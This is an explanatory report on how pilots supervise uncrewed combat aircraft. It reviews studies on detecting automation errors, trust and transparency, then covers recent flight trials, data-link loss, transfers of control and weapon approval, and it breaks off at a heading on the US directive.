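If an uncrewed aircraft makes a mistake after the handover, the pilot can limit the damage only by noticing it in time. Researchers have tested error detection in two ways. In some experiments, participants know that part of what they see will be wrong and have to find it. In others, the errors come without warning, as they usually would on a real mission.

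### Checking a target while flying

A drone that finds a possible target may ask the crew of the fighter to confirm it. *Cognitive Reinforcement for Aircrew Coordination With Autonomous Collaborative Platforms in Next-Generation Fighters* (Hurault, Jarry and colleagues, 2026) tested 40 French military aircrew on this task. Each wore a virtual-reality headset and flew a low-altitude route for 15 minutes. Every 90 seconds, the cockpit display showed a picture from a simulated drone and a short statement about where the target was relative to another object. The participant had 10 seconds to mark the statement as correct or incorrect.

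The task is harder than it sounds because compass directions in the picture depend on which way the camera faces. If the camera faces south, for instance, a truck to the left of a building in the picture is east of it.

Half of the statements were wrong, so guessing would give an error rate of about 50%. On the first flight, the two groups had error rates of 48% and 51%, no better than guessing.

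Eighteen of them then spent 45 minutes at an ordinary computer, judging 160 more examples and seeing the right answer after each one. The next day their error rate was 25%, compared with 43% for the 22 who had no training. They also answered faster, in 6.0 seconds rather than 7.1. Workload ratings fell by similar amounts in both groups, so the training itself did not make the flight feel easier.

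That is a large gain from a short course, but the trained participants still got one statement in four wrong on a task they had practised the day before. The paper also combines two kinds of mistake in a single error rate. In combat, approving a false statement could mean attacking the wrong truck, while rejecting a true one would waste an opportunity. The drone's statements were wrong half the time, and no air force would field such a drone. With a more accurate one, crews would meet fewer errors but might also look for them less carefully.

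### Misleading confidence scores

*Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025) tested a task closer to commanding CCAs. Fourteen military pilots and 14 people with little or no flying experience sat in an F-16 simulator and directed four CCAs from a tablet. In each of four missions of up to 15 minutes, they had to deal with five possible air defence targets, some real and some decoys.

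For each one, the tablet combined the CCAs' sensor readings into a confidence score from 0 to 100%. Under the mission rules, a score above 80% was a recommendation to attack. Participants could open the readings from the individual aircraft to check the combined score. After each decision, the tablet showed them whether they had been right.

The researchers made some of the scores misleading. According to the paper's text, all five scores were accurate in one mission, only the first three in another, only the last two in a third, and none in the fourth. A table in the paper gives a different schedule for two of the missions, but the results fit the text better. Scielzo and Lin compared the two missions that began with accurate scores with the two that began with misleading ones. Eight of the ten scores were accurate in the first pair, and two of the ten in the second.

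Participants rated their trust during the missions on a scale from 1 to 5. Trust averaged 3.82 in the mostly accurate missions and 2.37 in the mostly misleading ones. When the scores were misleading, participants complied with their recommendations significantly less often and were significantly less accurate at telling targets from decoys. The differences between missions accounted for more than half of the variation in both compliance and accuracy, which is a large effect, although the paper shows the averages for these two measures only in a chart.

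People reacted to bad advice, but not well enough to make up for it. This is understandable, because a pilot who distrusts a score still has to work out the right answer from four sets of sensor readings while flying.

The reports after each decision also made the problem much easier to notice. A participant who attacked a decoy soon found out, whereas a pilot on a real mission might find out hours later or never. The experiment therefore shows that people lower their trust when told about errors, but not that they detect errors themselves. The paper doesn't report how often participants opened the individual sensor readings, which would have helped to distinguish the two.

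When the scores were accurate at first and then went wrong, average trust was not significantly lower than when they stayed accurate throughout. Scielzo and Lin conclude that the first few recommendations anchor people's opinion of the system. If so, a pilot could go on trusting a CCA's sensors after the enemy has started to jam them. But trust was averaged over the whole mission, and three of the five scores were accurate in the mission where they later went wrong, so a good start would have raised the average even if trust fell sharply at the end.

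The evidence on workload is more limited. In half of the missions, some fishing boats turned hostile and participants had to steer around them. The paper doesn't report the average workload for each condition. One of the missions with hostile boats also began with three misleading scores. In that mission, people who reported a higher workload complied less (a correlation of -0.51) and classified fewer targets correctly (-0.45). The researchers found no such link in the other three missions and suspect that avoiding the boats wasn't demanding enough. The direction of cause is also unclear, since people may have rated the mission as harder because they kept getting the wrong answer.

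The experiment also doesn't show whether pilots catch more errors than novices, because Scielzo and Lin don't report accuracy or compliance for the two groups separately. The pilots were more willing than the novices to trust technology in general (3.96 versus 3.58 out of 5) and made more favourable comments about the CCAs, but the two groups expressed distrust about equally often. The pilots were also 17 years older on average, so flying experience may not explain the difference.

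Some of the data are also missing. Twenty-eight people flew four missions each, for a total of 112, but the published statistics imply that the main comparisons used between 76 and 88 of them.

### Errors that nobody mentioned

The same company, the simulation and training firm CAE, ran an earlier experiment without warning participants about errors. In *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments* (Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues, 2023), 28 people used four or eight simulated drones to find tornado survivors and bring them supplies. Five had worked as drone pilots or sensor operators. Nobody had to fly an aircraft at the same time.

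The software suggested routes for the drones, switching between good and poor routes every three minutes. The poor routes could lead a drone through smoke or out of the search area. Participants could look at a suggested route before accepting or rejecting it, or decide without looking.

The 28 participants looked before deciding 81% of the time, and accepted almost three times as many good routes as poor ones. Yet when asked at the end, only 15 said they had noticed any change in quality. The other 13 had also accepted more good routes than poor ones, so they had judged individual routes fairly sensibly but missed the pattern. A pilot who misses the pattern has no reason to start checking more often when the software's routes get worse for a while.

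Participants also rejected more good routes in missions where the first few suggestions were poor. They didn't know that the quality would change, so the poor early suggestions led them to turn down useful advice later.

Hartzler and colleagues think people checked so often because they had time. Fighter pilots may not have that time, and in the German full-mission trial of 2020, pilots kept their monitoring of the uncrewed aircraft to a minimum. Checking was also easy in the tornado task, because a bad route was visible on the map. In Dudek's trial, a default altitude put drones above the clouds, but nothing on the map looked wrong, and some pilots took a while to notice the problem.

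### Does one faulty aircraft lower trust in the others?

A pilot who notices an error in one aircraft still has to decide whether to keep using the others. If one of four aircraft misbehaves and the pilot stops using all of them, the mission loses four aircraft to a single fault. Psychologists use the term "pull-down effect" for cases where one unreliable machine lowers people's trust in reliable ones nearby. Keller and Rice reported the effect in 2009, in laboratory work with automated aids.

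It also appeared in an experiment in *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration* (Shaw, 2022), the final report on a project that ended in 2019. In the experiment, 161 students each supervised four simulated drones. Software labelled the vehicles in the drones' photographs as enemy or friendly, and the students could look at each photograph for up to 2.5 seconds or accept the label without looking. For some students, one drone's labels were right only 70% of the time, while the other three drones' labels were always right.

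Students who received no information about accuracy trusted all four drones about equally and checked them about equally often. A second group learned each drone's accuracy in advance and found out after every answer whether it was right. These students trusted the unreliable drone less than the reliable ones but performed only slightly better than the first group, apparently because knowing that a drone is unreliable didn't tell them which of its answers were wrong.

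The US Air Force then looked for the effect in fighter pilots. Thirteen experienced pilots each flew six scenarios in a cockpit simulator with four CCAs. In four of the scenarios, one CCA was unreliable. Joseph Lyons and colleagues published the results as *Is the Pull-Down Effect Overstated?*, and Dolan (2024) describes them in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms*.

In Mator and Piper's 2023 slides, *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems*, the faulty aircraft lagged behind the formation and then corrected itself. Pilots had 20 seconds to report the problem before an air battle manager pointed it out over the headset. At the end of each scenario, the pilot chose one of the four aircraft to attack a ground target.

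The pilots trusted the faulty aircraft less and found it more mentally demanding, but their trust in the other three did not fall significantly. The researchers had also given some teams two kinds of aircraft, with different names and supposedly different capabilities, to see whether this would help pilots judge them separately, but it made no difference.

A nonsignificant result can mean that there is no effect or that the study was too small to detect one. Suppose the faulty aircraft causes a moderate drop in trust in the others, equal to half the standard deviation of the pilots' individual changes. In a simple comparison of two ratings from each person, a study of 13 pilots would detect that drop only about 38% of the time. Researchers would need about 34 pilots to raise that chance to 80%. Each pilot in the Air Force study encountered 24 aircraft, which makes that pilot's average more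 reliable but doesn't show how much other pilots would differ. Lyons told Dolan that the sample was "pretty small" and that the finding needs replication.

The pilots also had an easier problem than the students. An aircraft dropping out of formation is easy to see, and the battle manager told any pilot who missed it. The fault had little to do with the strike and fixed itself. Students without information had to work out from glimpses of photographs that one drone was mislabelling vehicles. The difference in results could come from the pilots' expertise, as the study's title suggests, or from the kind of fault. The pilots always learned of the fault within seconds, so the experiment measured how they judged a known fault but not whether they would have noticed one themselves.

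Shared software is another reason not to treat the pull-down effect purely as a bias. The American CCAs are to share mission software, so if one aircraft makes an error, the other three may make it too, and the pilot would then be right to distrust all four. A damaged sensor on one aircraft, however, is not evidence that the others are faulty. A pilot needs to know which kind of fault has occurred to respond sensibly, but either kind could cause an aircraft to lag in formation.

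### Why good automation makes rare errors harder to catch

Checking takes time, so someone who has checked a system 50 times and found no errors will usually, and reasonably, check it less. They are then paying less attention when the system next makes an error.

More automation can make people less aware of what is happening and worse at recovering when it fails. This is called the lumberjack effect, after the idea that the higher the trees are, the harder they fall. Onnasch and colleagues found support for it in a meta-analysis of earlier studies, though later researchers have found exceptions.

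*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) tested 204 students on a simulated air traffic control task. For half of them, software highlighted pairs of aircraft that might come too close and left the decision to the student. For the rest, it resolved these conflicts itself. Both versions missed the same six of 30 conflicts, and students whose software only highlighted pairs dealt with those six faster.

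Students also resolved fewer of the conflicts that the software had missed when their workload was above their own average. This matters for fighter pilots, who are likely to delegate most when they are busiest. Higher trust than usual went with resolving more of the missed conflicts, but an earlier study by the same group had linked it with slower responses, so trust alone appears to be a poor guide to who will catch an error.

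Noticing an error may not be enough to fix it. People who only supervise a system that seldom fails can have trouble finding the source of a problem and choosing what to do about it, according to *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*. A pilot who notices a CCA heading the wrong way has to work out what happened in the last few minutes before giving a useful order.

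In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023), 193 people, mostly students, chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 120 missions, with advice from software that was either 65% or 90% reliable. Among those who saw a detailed account of the software's reasoning, people using the less reliable version rejected 76% of its wrong recommendations, compared with 65% for people using the more reliable version. Automation bias would predict this difference, but the evidence is modest because the difference was significant only in a planned one-sided comparison, and reliability made no difference among people who saw a less detailed account.

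Even taken at face value, the figures are not a reason to use less accurate automation. If 35 out of 100 recommendations from one system are wrong and people catch 76% of those errors, about eight get through. If ten out of 100 are wrong and people catch 65%, only three or four get through.

The more reliable system becomes dangerous when conditions change. If an enemy introduced a new decoy, a 90% reliable system could suddenly become 50% reliable, and pilots would still check it as if it were 90% reliable. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* summarises earlier research suggesting that automation below roughly 70 to 75% reliability can leave people worse off than having none. The automation in the F-16 simulator's misleading missions was far below that range.

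DSIAC's *Data-Optimized Human-Machine Teaming With Robotic Wingmen* describes a series of friendly-fire incidents involving the Patriot air-defence missile system. People were supposed to supervise the system, but they trusted it so much that it was in practice a fully autonomous weapon, which raises legal as well as practical problems. The article also lists poor training, little time to think and a weak understanding of the system among the causes of such incidents, so better-calibrated trust would probably not have prevented them all.

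### Does it help to show the machine's reasons?

One remedy is transparency, which means showing people how the software reached its advice. *Transparent systems, opaque results* summarises a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues, which found that transparency made people working with automation much more accurate and also faster, but more dependent on the automation.

Two Australian experiments show where that gain in accuracy comes from: the study by Gegoff and colleagues, and *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024). In the second, 131 students did a similar task with software that was right 75% of the time. The software compared the two vehicles on travel time, fuel use and how easily an enemy could discover them, allowing for hazards such as storms. A more transparent display showed which hazards the software had counted and how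 much each had changed the result.

| Measure | Gegoff and colleagues, from less to more detail | Tatasciore and colleagues, from less to more detail |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 88% to 94% | 86% to 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | No significant change | 72% to 73% |
| Time for a correct decision | 18.0 to 13.5 seconds | 11.7 to 10.7 seconds |
| Workload | 57.6 to 53.0 out of 100 | 4.5 to 4.2 out of 10 |

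(In the study by Gegoff and colleagues, people also had to judge correctly whether the software's information was accurate for an acceptance to count.)

Seeing the reasons for the software's advice made people quicker and more willing to take good advice. It didn't help them reject bad advice, although the detailed display contained the evidence they needed. When the software overlooked a storm, for example, the storm's symbol was missing from its chart, but the chart could still look much like one supporting good advice. To notice the omission, a person had to compare the chart with the map.

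Workload fell slightly, whereas in a 2025 experiment by Vogl and colleagues, explanations raised US Army aviators' workload and reduced their understanding. Gegoff and colleagues think that symbols and charts may be easier to take in than the text that most earlier researchers had used. The students also had no other tasks. They had up to 25 seconds for each decision in one experiment and 60 in the other, while a pilot flying a fighter may have time only for a glance.

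The software can also estimate how likely its advice is to be right. About half of the students in the 2024 experiment saw each recommendation labelled as "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and learned beforehand that these meant a 90% and 60% chance of being right. They rejected 74% of the wrong recommendations labelled "somewhat" confident, but 64% of those labelled "highly" confident.

Using the labels this way was fairly sensible, because only five in every 50 "highly confident" recommendations were wrong, compared with 20 in every 50 of the others. Counting both kinds of mistake, the students chose the right vehicle about 88% of the time with the stronger label and 82% with the weaker one. But students who never saw the labels did just as well overall. The labels also reflected how often the recommendations were wrong, unlike the misleading scores in the F-16 simulator. A confidence figure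 helps pilots decide when to look harder only if it drops when the software is likely to be wrong, and software may still give a high figure when it encounters an unfamiliar decoy.

### Watching an autopilot and doing other work

If an AI system flies a fighter pilot's own jet during a dogfight, the pilot has more time for the CCAs but must also make sure that the jet isn't about to hit something. Checking the jet, like directing the CCAs, may compete with the pilot's other monitoring.

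Smith and Schnell (2026), in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, studied this division of attention at the University of Iowa, with partial funding from DARPA's programme on AI in air combat. Participants did tasks connected with the fight during live combat manoeuvres, while an autonomous agent supposedly controlled their aircraft. The researchers measured participants' gaze, head movements, task performance, workload and trust, with and without a new "attention calibration" system meant to help them split their attention between the autopilot and their other tasks.

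With the system, they performed the tasks better, trusted the autopilot more and had a lower workload. The abstract doesn't report the number of participants or the size of these changes, so the study supports the idea but doesn't show how much pilots would gain from it.

These gains don't prove that the pilots were safer, because a pilot who stopped watching would probably also do more of the other work and feel less busy. To show that the system improves safety, researchers would have to give the autopilot an unannounced fault and compare how quickly pilots notice it with and without the system.

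An earlier thesis from the same university, *An exploration of pilot workload and attention in autonomously piloted fighter aircraft* (Thompson, 2022), examined which parts of a dogfight affect the human pilot's workload while an AI pilot is flying. The possible factors it considered included the distance between the aircraft and their relative positions. An attention aid could use such information to delay a minor message until the two jets have moved apart.

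### Telling a surprise from a fault

In nearly all of these experiments, every piece of advice was either right or wrong, and the researchers knew which. A pilot watching a CCA often won't have such a clear standard. Major Greg Search, the first US Air Force pilot to operate one, argues in *A Rulebook for Surprises* (2026) that the hardest part of testing was behaviour that was unexpected but correct.

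If part of a patrol area becomes unavailable, a human wingman would probably follow the new boundary, but a CCA might cut across the corner to cover more ground. A test pilot's instinct is to stop an aircraft that does something surprising. Pilots who did this every time would lose much of the benefit of delegating, since the software is there partly to find solutions they haven't thought of.

But some surprises are faults. On the first live flight of a CCA under its autonomy software, the aircraft had to hold an altitude and speed and stay within an area on the map. It made an inappropriate turn, and Search overrode it with a preplanned heading to reduce the risk of a collision. This was a controlled test with an expert on call, and the pilot had little else to do. A pilot directing four CCAs in combat would have to notice the same turn on a map and decide whether there was a good reason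 for it before the aircraft reached anybody else's airspace.

Search recommends that the Air Force write a manual for judging such behaviour. The manual would rate each task by its difficulty for the software, which may differ from its difficulty for a person. Simulators would provide the odds that an aircraft will do a given task correctly, and the manual would rate a task as riskier when the pilot has little time to give commands. For example, a pilot who knew that the software handled rectangular patrol areas well and irregular ones badly would know when to watch a turn closely.

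Such odds would be much more useful than a general feeling of trust, but they hold only for conditions like those in the simulator. Search acknowledges that sensor data may be worse on a real mission and that a software update can introduce a new error into a well-tested system. The consequences of a wrong guess also matter. A doubtful pilot can freely override a turn on patrol, because overriding a correct one wastes only a few minutes. If the aircraft is dodging a missile, the same mistake could destroy it, and the pilot has the least time to work out what the turn was for.

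## What have flight trials shown?

Flight trials can test things a simulator can't, such as whether a radio link holds between two manoeuvring jets and whether an uncrewed aircraft does what the cockpit display shows. Since 2024, companies and air forces have publicised several flights in which a person in one aircraft gave tasks to another aircraft. The public accounts don't include workload ratings, response times or counts of wrong orders, so they can't confirm or contradict the simulator results.

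### Target assignments from a trainer jet

In the 2024 test by Lockheed Martin and the University of Iowa, the battle manager sat in an L-39 trainer and used a touchscreen to assign targets to two older L-29 trainers in a simulated air battle. AI software flew the L-29s through their autopilots. According to The Aviationist, the L-29s worked together against two mock enemy aircraft, using virtual weapons. Two earlier tests in the series did not have a person overseeing the software in real time.

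Both L-29s carried safety pilots, whose whole task was to watch for trouble and take over if the software did something dangerous. This was a sensible precaution, but it also made the battle manager's job easier. In combat, the pilot giving the orders would also have to watch for trouble on every aircraft, from a distance.

Lockheed Martin announced what the jets did but not how hard the battle manager had to work. Researchers at the University of Iowa also study pilots' workload in air combat, so they may have measured the battle manager's workload.

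### The F-22 flights

On 21 October 2025, an F-22 pilot used a tablet to command an MQ-20 drone over a Nevada test range. According to TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission*, each aircraft carried an L3Harris radio, and the tablet worked through a computer module added to the F-22 to make new software easier to install.

The details come from the companies involved. General Atomics, which makes the MQ-20, paid for the flight and was competing for a CCA production contract at the time. It called the flight an internal demonstration, while Lockheed Martin said it had "led and orchestrated" the test, according to Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025).

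Neither company has said clearly how much the pilot delegated. General Atomics described a "hypothetical mission", and Lockheed Martin (2025) said the pilot sent "control directions", which could mean anything from a new heading to a whole patrol. Alert 5's *GA-ASI’s MQ-20 takes tactical orders from an F-22 pilot* describes the flight mainly as a test of whether the two aircraft could communicate reliably.

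The Aviationist's *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test* (2026) reports on a second flight, from Edwards Air Force Base in California, in which the F-22 pilot's orders ranged from waypoint changes to simulated engagements. General Atomics, which announced the flight, hasn't published how many orders of each kind the pilot gave or how many the pilot had to correct.

The F-22 flight of early October 2026 is better evidence because the Air Force announced it and the uncrewed aircraft was a real CCA, a YFQ-44A (the test version of the FQ-44). D'Urso (2026), in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*, quotes the Air Force's statement that the pilot issued "high-level tactical directives to a single YFQ-44A". The YFQ-44A's software turned these into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. Crewed fighters had already flown beside both CCA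 designs that summer, but their pilots had not controlled the uncrewed aircraft.

Specialist units, rather than an ordinary squadron, were behind the test. 曾 (2026) reports in *首次！座艙中直接下達指令 美F-22空中即時指揮YFQ-44A*, for the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, that they included a test wing, a test and evaluation squadron, a software engineering group and the Experimental Operations Unit, which works out how to use CCAs.

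A month later, Shield AI's software flew several CCAs in formation and carried out tactics for air combat beyond visual range, according to Stassis (2026) in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*. This is progress in how the aircraft coordinate with one another, but a pilot could still find a well-coordinated group hard to direct.

### A missile shot with four orders

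Australia has tested giving control to a crew member other than the pilot. Its MQ-28 Ghost Bat, an uncrewed jet made by Boeing, has flown under the command of an operator in the cabin of an E-7A Wedgetail, a surveillance version of the Boeing 737 airliner.

Boeing (2025) reports that in June 2025 one such operator controlled two MQ-28s in flight and a simulated third on a mission against an airborne target. That December, an MQ-28 shot down a target drone with an AIM-120 missile over the Woomera range. The Australian Department of Defence (2025) confirms the shot and calls the MQ-28 one of the first CCAs to hit an aerial target with a live weapon.

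According to Forecast International's *Ghost Bat Goes Lethal* (2025), an F/A-18F Super Hornet found and tracked the target and sent the data to the other two aircraft. The MQ-28 then adjusted its own flight path and fired once the E-7A had authorised the attack.

Colin Miller, who runs Boeing's Phantom Works, said the operator gave only four major commands: take off, fly a patrol, intercept the target, and arm and fire. This is a clear example of delegation, though the count comes from the manufacturer.

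The count of four orders leaves out whatever the operator read, checked and said over the radio, so the workload may not have been low. The Super Hornet's crew did the tracking, and two crewed aircraft supported one uncrewed aircraft in this trial, whereas a CCA pilot is supposed to manage several alone.

| Trial | Who gave the orders | Controls | What the person delegated | Main source of the details |
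|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa, 2024 | Battle manager in an L-39 | Touchscreen | Attacks on two mock enemies by two L-29s | Lockheed Martin |
| Woomera, June 2025 | Operator in an E-7A | Controls aboard the E-7A | A mission by two real MQ-28s and a digital one | Boeing |
| Nevada, October 2025 | F-22 pilot | Tablet | A mock mission by one MQ-20 | The manufacturers |
| Woomera, December 2025 | Operator in an E-7A | Controls aboard the E-7A | Patrol, interception and a missile shot by one MQ-28 | Boeing and the Australian government |
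| Edwards, February 2026 | F-22 pilot | Bashi tablet interface | Manoeuvres, a patrol and mock engagements by one MQ-20 | General Atomics |
| October 2026 | F-22 pilot | Cockpit interface | Manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks by one YFQ-44A | US Air Force |

### What can one successful flight prove?

These flights show that an uncrewed aircraft can receive and carry out an order sent from another aircraft's cockpit. That is an achievement because the two aircraft, often from different companies, need compatible radios, software and controls.

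The US Air Force also tests in stages whether uncrewed aircraft carry out operators' commands. Testers first flew the YFQ-44A with inert weapons, then confirmed in a simulated environment that it carried out commands precisely, according to *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*. In July 2026, a YFQ-44A fired an AIM-120 missile at a digital target over the Mojave Desert.

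A single success is weak evidence of reliability, because a system that failed half the time would still have an even chance of producing one. To show with 95% confidence that a kind of order fails less than 5% of the time, a test team would need 59 successes in a row under conditions similar to those of interest. The teams may have flown many more tests than they announced, but companies have little reason to publicise failures.

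The step from a working aircraft to a pilot who can manage several is even bigger. In all three F-22 flights, an expert team had prepared the test, the pilot commanded one aircraft, and any enemy was simulated. The interface may seem simple on such a flight just because the pilot can give a single aircraft plenty of attention. General Atomics said its 2025 flight showed "the art of the possible", which is a fair description of what a demonstration does.

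The Air Force has begun to involve people more like the eventual users. In spring 2026, its Experimental Operations Unit ran an exercise with the YFQ-44A at Edwards. The U.S. Air Force's *Experimental Operations Unit accelerates Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* presents this as a move towards running operator-led experiments earlier. These operators should find practical problems that engineers miss, but because working with CCAs is their job, they will soon know the aircraft far better than an ordinary F-22 pilot does.

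A flight test of workload could be fairly simple. Pilots from a regular squadron could fly the same mission with no CCAs, with one and with four. Researchers would record their flying, workload ratings, and every late or mistaken order. They could also trigger a harmless fault in one CCA without warning and measure how long each pilot took to notice.

### Emerald Flag

The US Air Force's CCAs have now gone to their first large exercise, Emerald Flag in Florida. *USAF 'Fighter Drones' Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) reports that flight trackers followed two YFQ-42s and two YFQ-44s from Nevada to Tyndall Air Force Base. Aviation Week's *USAF Autonomous Fighters Undergoing Biggest Test Yet* also reports four aircraft in the trial.

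The Air Force had published no results by early December 2026. In September, Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, the Experimental Operations Unit's director of operations, said the CCAs would join older and newer crewed fighters in an attack on enemy air power. The unit would also demonstrate a complete chain of CCA actions live for the first time. Bartlett expected the CCAs to play a small part. Some of the unit's questions were basic, such as whether the radio works and whether the "target" button does what it should.

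Bartlett also hoped the exercise would build trust, and it may well do so because pilots will see the aircraft for themselves. But a smooth exercise would raise trust whether or not the pilots could have handled a failure, so the Air Force would learn more if it also recorded what the pilots checked and missed.

The trip to Florida was itself a test, because the route is about 1,785 miles long and neither design can currently refuel in the air. US aviation authorities also tightly restrict where uncrewed aircraft can fly, and Trevithick and Altman are sure that crewed chase planes went along.

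Before Emerald Flag, another aircraft of this type, an MQ-28, took part in Valiant Shield, a large exercise held in the Pacific earlier in 2026. The Experimental Operations Unit was also involved, although the MQ-28 isn't officially part of the US Air Force's CCA programme.

### When the data link fails

The radio links worked in the reported flights. In a war, an enemy would try to jam them, and a hill or a hard turn can also block the signal for a few seconds.

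When the link between a pilot and a CCA fails, neither has confirmation of which messages the other received. Suppose a pilot tells a CCA to leave its patrol and search a valley, and the link fails before the acknowledgement arrives. The CCA may have received the order and be on its way to the valley, or it may still be on patrol. If the pilot sends a second aircraft to the valley, the two could end up in the same airspace.

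The CCA also has to decide when the link has really failed. If it waits only two seconds, it will abandon tasks because of harmless interruptions. If it waits 30 seconds at 800 km/h, it will fly nearly 7 kilometres without anyone able to stop it. After that limit, an aircraft can follow a plan that its crew loaded before take-off. There are a few basic options:

- It can finish its current task and then leave. This suits a reconnaissance task in a clear area, but the pilot can't cancel the task if the situation changes.
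- It can circle at an agreed place and try to reconnect. Everyone knows where to find it, possibly including the enemy.
- It can fly home by a fixed route. This protects the aircraft but takes it out of the mission, so an enemy could remove a whole team of CCAs by jamming alone.

The right rule for a CCA that loses contact depends on its task. A CCA that is refuelling, flying close to a fighter or about to fire needs a different rule from one that is photographing a road. The pilot needs to know each aircraft's rule in advance because they can't ask once contact is lost. A pilot with four CCAs on different tasks might have to remember four rules, so the cockpit display should show the rule for each aircraft.

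Brandon Tseng of Shield AI told TWZ that the company's technology lets aircraft carry out a mission without a remote pilot, communications or GPS. Even if this manufacturer's claim is entirely true, a commander may not want an aircraft that has lost contact to continue, because an order that was sensible ten minutes ago may now send it towards friendly troops.

### Passing control to somebody else

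More than one person may command a CCA during a flight. In a typical MQ-28 mission, a launch and recovery operator on the ground oversees the take-off and then hands control to the crew of an E-7A, F-35A or Super Hornet, who give the aircraft its task. Control would return to the ground operator for the landing.

NAVAIR's *US NAVY GENERAL ATOMICS AND LOCKHEED MARTIN COMPLETE UNMANNED AVIATION CONTROL STATION* describes a demonstration in which Navy operators in Maryland controlled an MQ-20 flying from California. Their control station used satellites in low orbit to send flight commands and receive data from the aircraft's mission systems. A distant ground station could therefore take over an aircraft, provided that the satellite link survives. If a fighter pilot hands over the aircraft in the middle of a battle, the pilot and the ground operators must also agree on who is in charge.

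Suppose an F-22 pilot is low on fuel and wants to pass a CCA to an F-35 pilot. The F-35 pilot needs to know:

- where the CCA is, and how much fuel and which weapons it has left
- what it is doing now, including any limits on the task, such as a village it must avoid
- which other aircraft are waiting for it to finish
- whether it has developed a fault
- what it will do if it loses contact

The F-22 pilot needs less information but must be certain of it. They need confirmation that the F-35 pilot has accepted the CCA and that it now accepts commands only from the F-35. They also need to know which of their own plans depended on the CCA. For example, if a strike was waiting for the CCA to finish a search, somebody still has to tell the strike aircraft when the search is done.

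If two pilots misunderstand when control of the CCA passes between them, each may think the other has it, leaving it without a commander, or both may send it conflicting orders. Software can prevent the conflict by accepting orders from only one controller at a time, but an aircraft that strictly follows this rule could ignore the only pilot able to save it. The rules therefore need to let another pilot take over when the previous controller has been shot down or jammed.

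Transfers of control can go wrong even between two consoles in the same room. In April 2006, a Predator B of the US border protection agency crashed in Arizona after its pilot switched from a faulty console to the one beside it. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the pilot hadn't first matched the new console's controls to the old one's, and a lever on the new console was set to cut off the fuel. A CCA's controller assigns tasks instead of moving a fuel lever, but a similar mistake could occur if the new pilot's software starts with different settings for altitude or restricted areas.

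The US services also want to pass aircraft to one another. In TWZ's *Navy Carrier-Based Drones Will Be Able To Be Controlled*, Rear Admiral Andrew Loiselle of the Navy described exchanging control with the Air Force. To allow this, the two services agreed on four common standards, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Navy collaborating on 4 ‘fundamentals’ of CCA drones* (2023). These cover aircraft architecture, communication links, autonomy software architecture and ground control equipment. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Navy Eyes ‘Interchangeable’ CCAs with Air Force, Lessons from MQ-25* reports that in April 2025 Navy officials also spoke of common mission planning and perhaps sharing the aircraft themselves.

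Common standards let a pilot send an order that the software on another service's aircraft can read. But a Navy pilot and an Air Force pilot may still expect different behaviour from an order to patrol. Three years after the agreement, Trevithick and Altman still described seamless exchange as the end goal.

### Keeping wingmen from hitting the fighter

A CCA that loses its link or is handed to another controller still has to avoid the aircraft around it. In spring 2025, Colonel Derek Brannon, who directed the Marine Corps' aviation planning group, said the service still had "a lot to learn" about operating an uncrewed aircraft alongside an F-35 without the two "hitting each other". TWZ's *Making Sure Wingman Drones Don’t Hit Their Crewed Companions Still A Challenge* treats his comments as a reason for caution about more ambitious plans for CCAs.

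According to the article, an earlier mock dogfight between the AI-controlled X-62A and a crewed F-16 was a less complete success than it looked. The two aircraft exchanged data directly the entire time, so the software may have received the F-16's position without having to find it with its own sensors. That information would not be available from an enemy, or from a friendly fighter whose link is jammed.

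Even a working link has a delay, which matters when aircraft are close together. In two seconds, a fighter in a level 5 G turn moves almost 100 metres from its original straight path. If a CCA steers by a two-second-old position, it could turn into the space the fighter has just entered. Engineers can require wider spacing, give the CCA sensors to detect nearby aircraft, or have it move away in an agreed direction when data stops arriving. Wider spacing is the simplest remedy, but crowded airspace limits how far apart aircraft can fly.

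Existing systems for detecting and avoiding other aircraft help only partly. The Marines are adding one to their MQ-9 drones, but TWZ points out that such systems are designed mainly for controlled airspace, where aircraft fly fairly predictable paths. A CCA has to keep clear of a fighter that may turn suddenly to avoid a missile, and the CCA may be dodging a missile too.

In July 2026, after Brannon spoke, an F-35A flew in formation with a YFQ-44. The Marines have picked the XQ-58 Valkyrie as their first CCA and are adding landing gear so it can use a runway. According to Breaking Defense (2026), Richard Rusnok of the Marine Corps said tests over the next couple of years would establish whether the aircraft is safe and effective to fly in that form.

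The F-35A's pilot wasn't commanding the YFQ-44 during the July flight and could concentrate on holding position. Doing both at once would be a harder test. In McMullen and Grass's simulator study, a few pilots almost stopped holding formation while they supervised drones, so the crewed fighter, as well as the drone, could drift out of position.

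## Does a pilot's approval amount to human control over weapons?

The crew of an E-7A authorised the attack before an MQ-28 shot down a target drone over Woomera in December 2025. Everyone knew what the target was because the test was planned. In a war, a pilot may have only a few seconds to approve an attack on something that only the uncrewed aircraft has detected. The pilot would still give the approval, but might have no real chance to decide differently.

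### What the US directive requires

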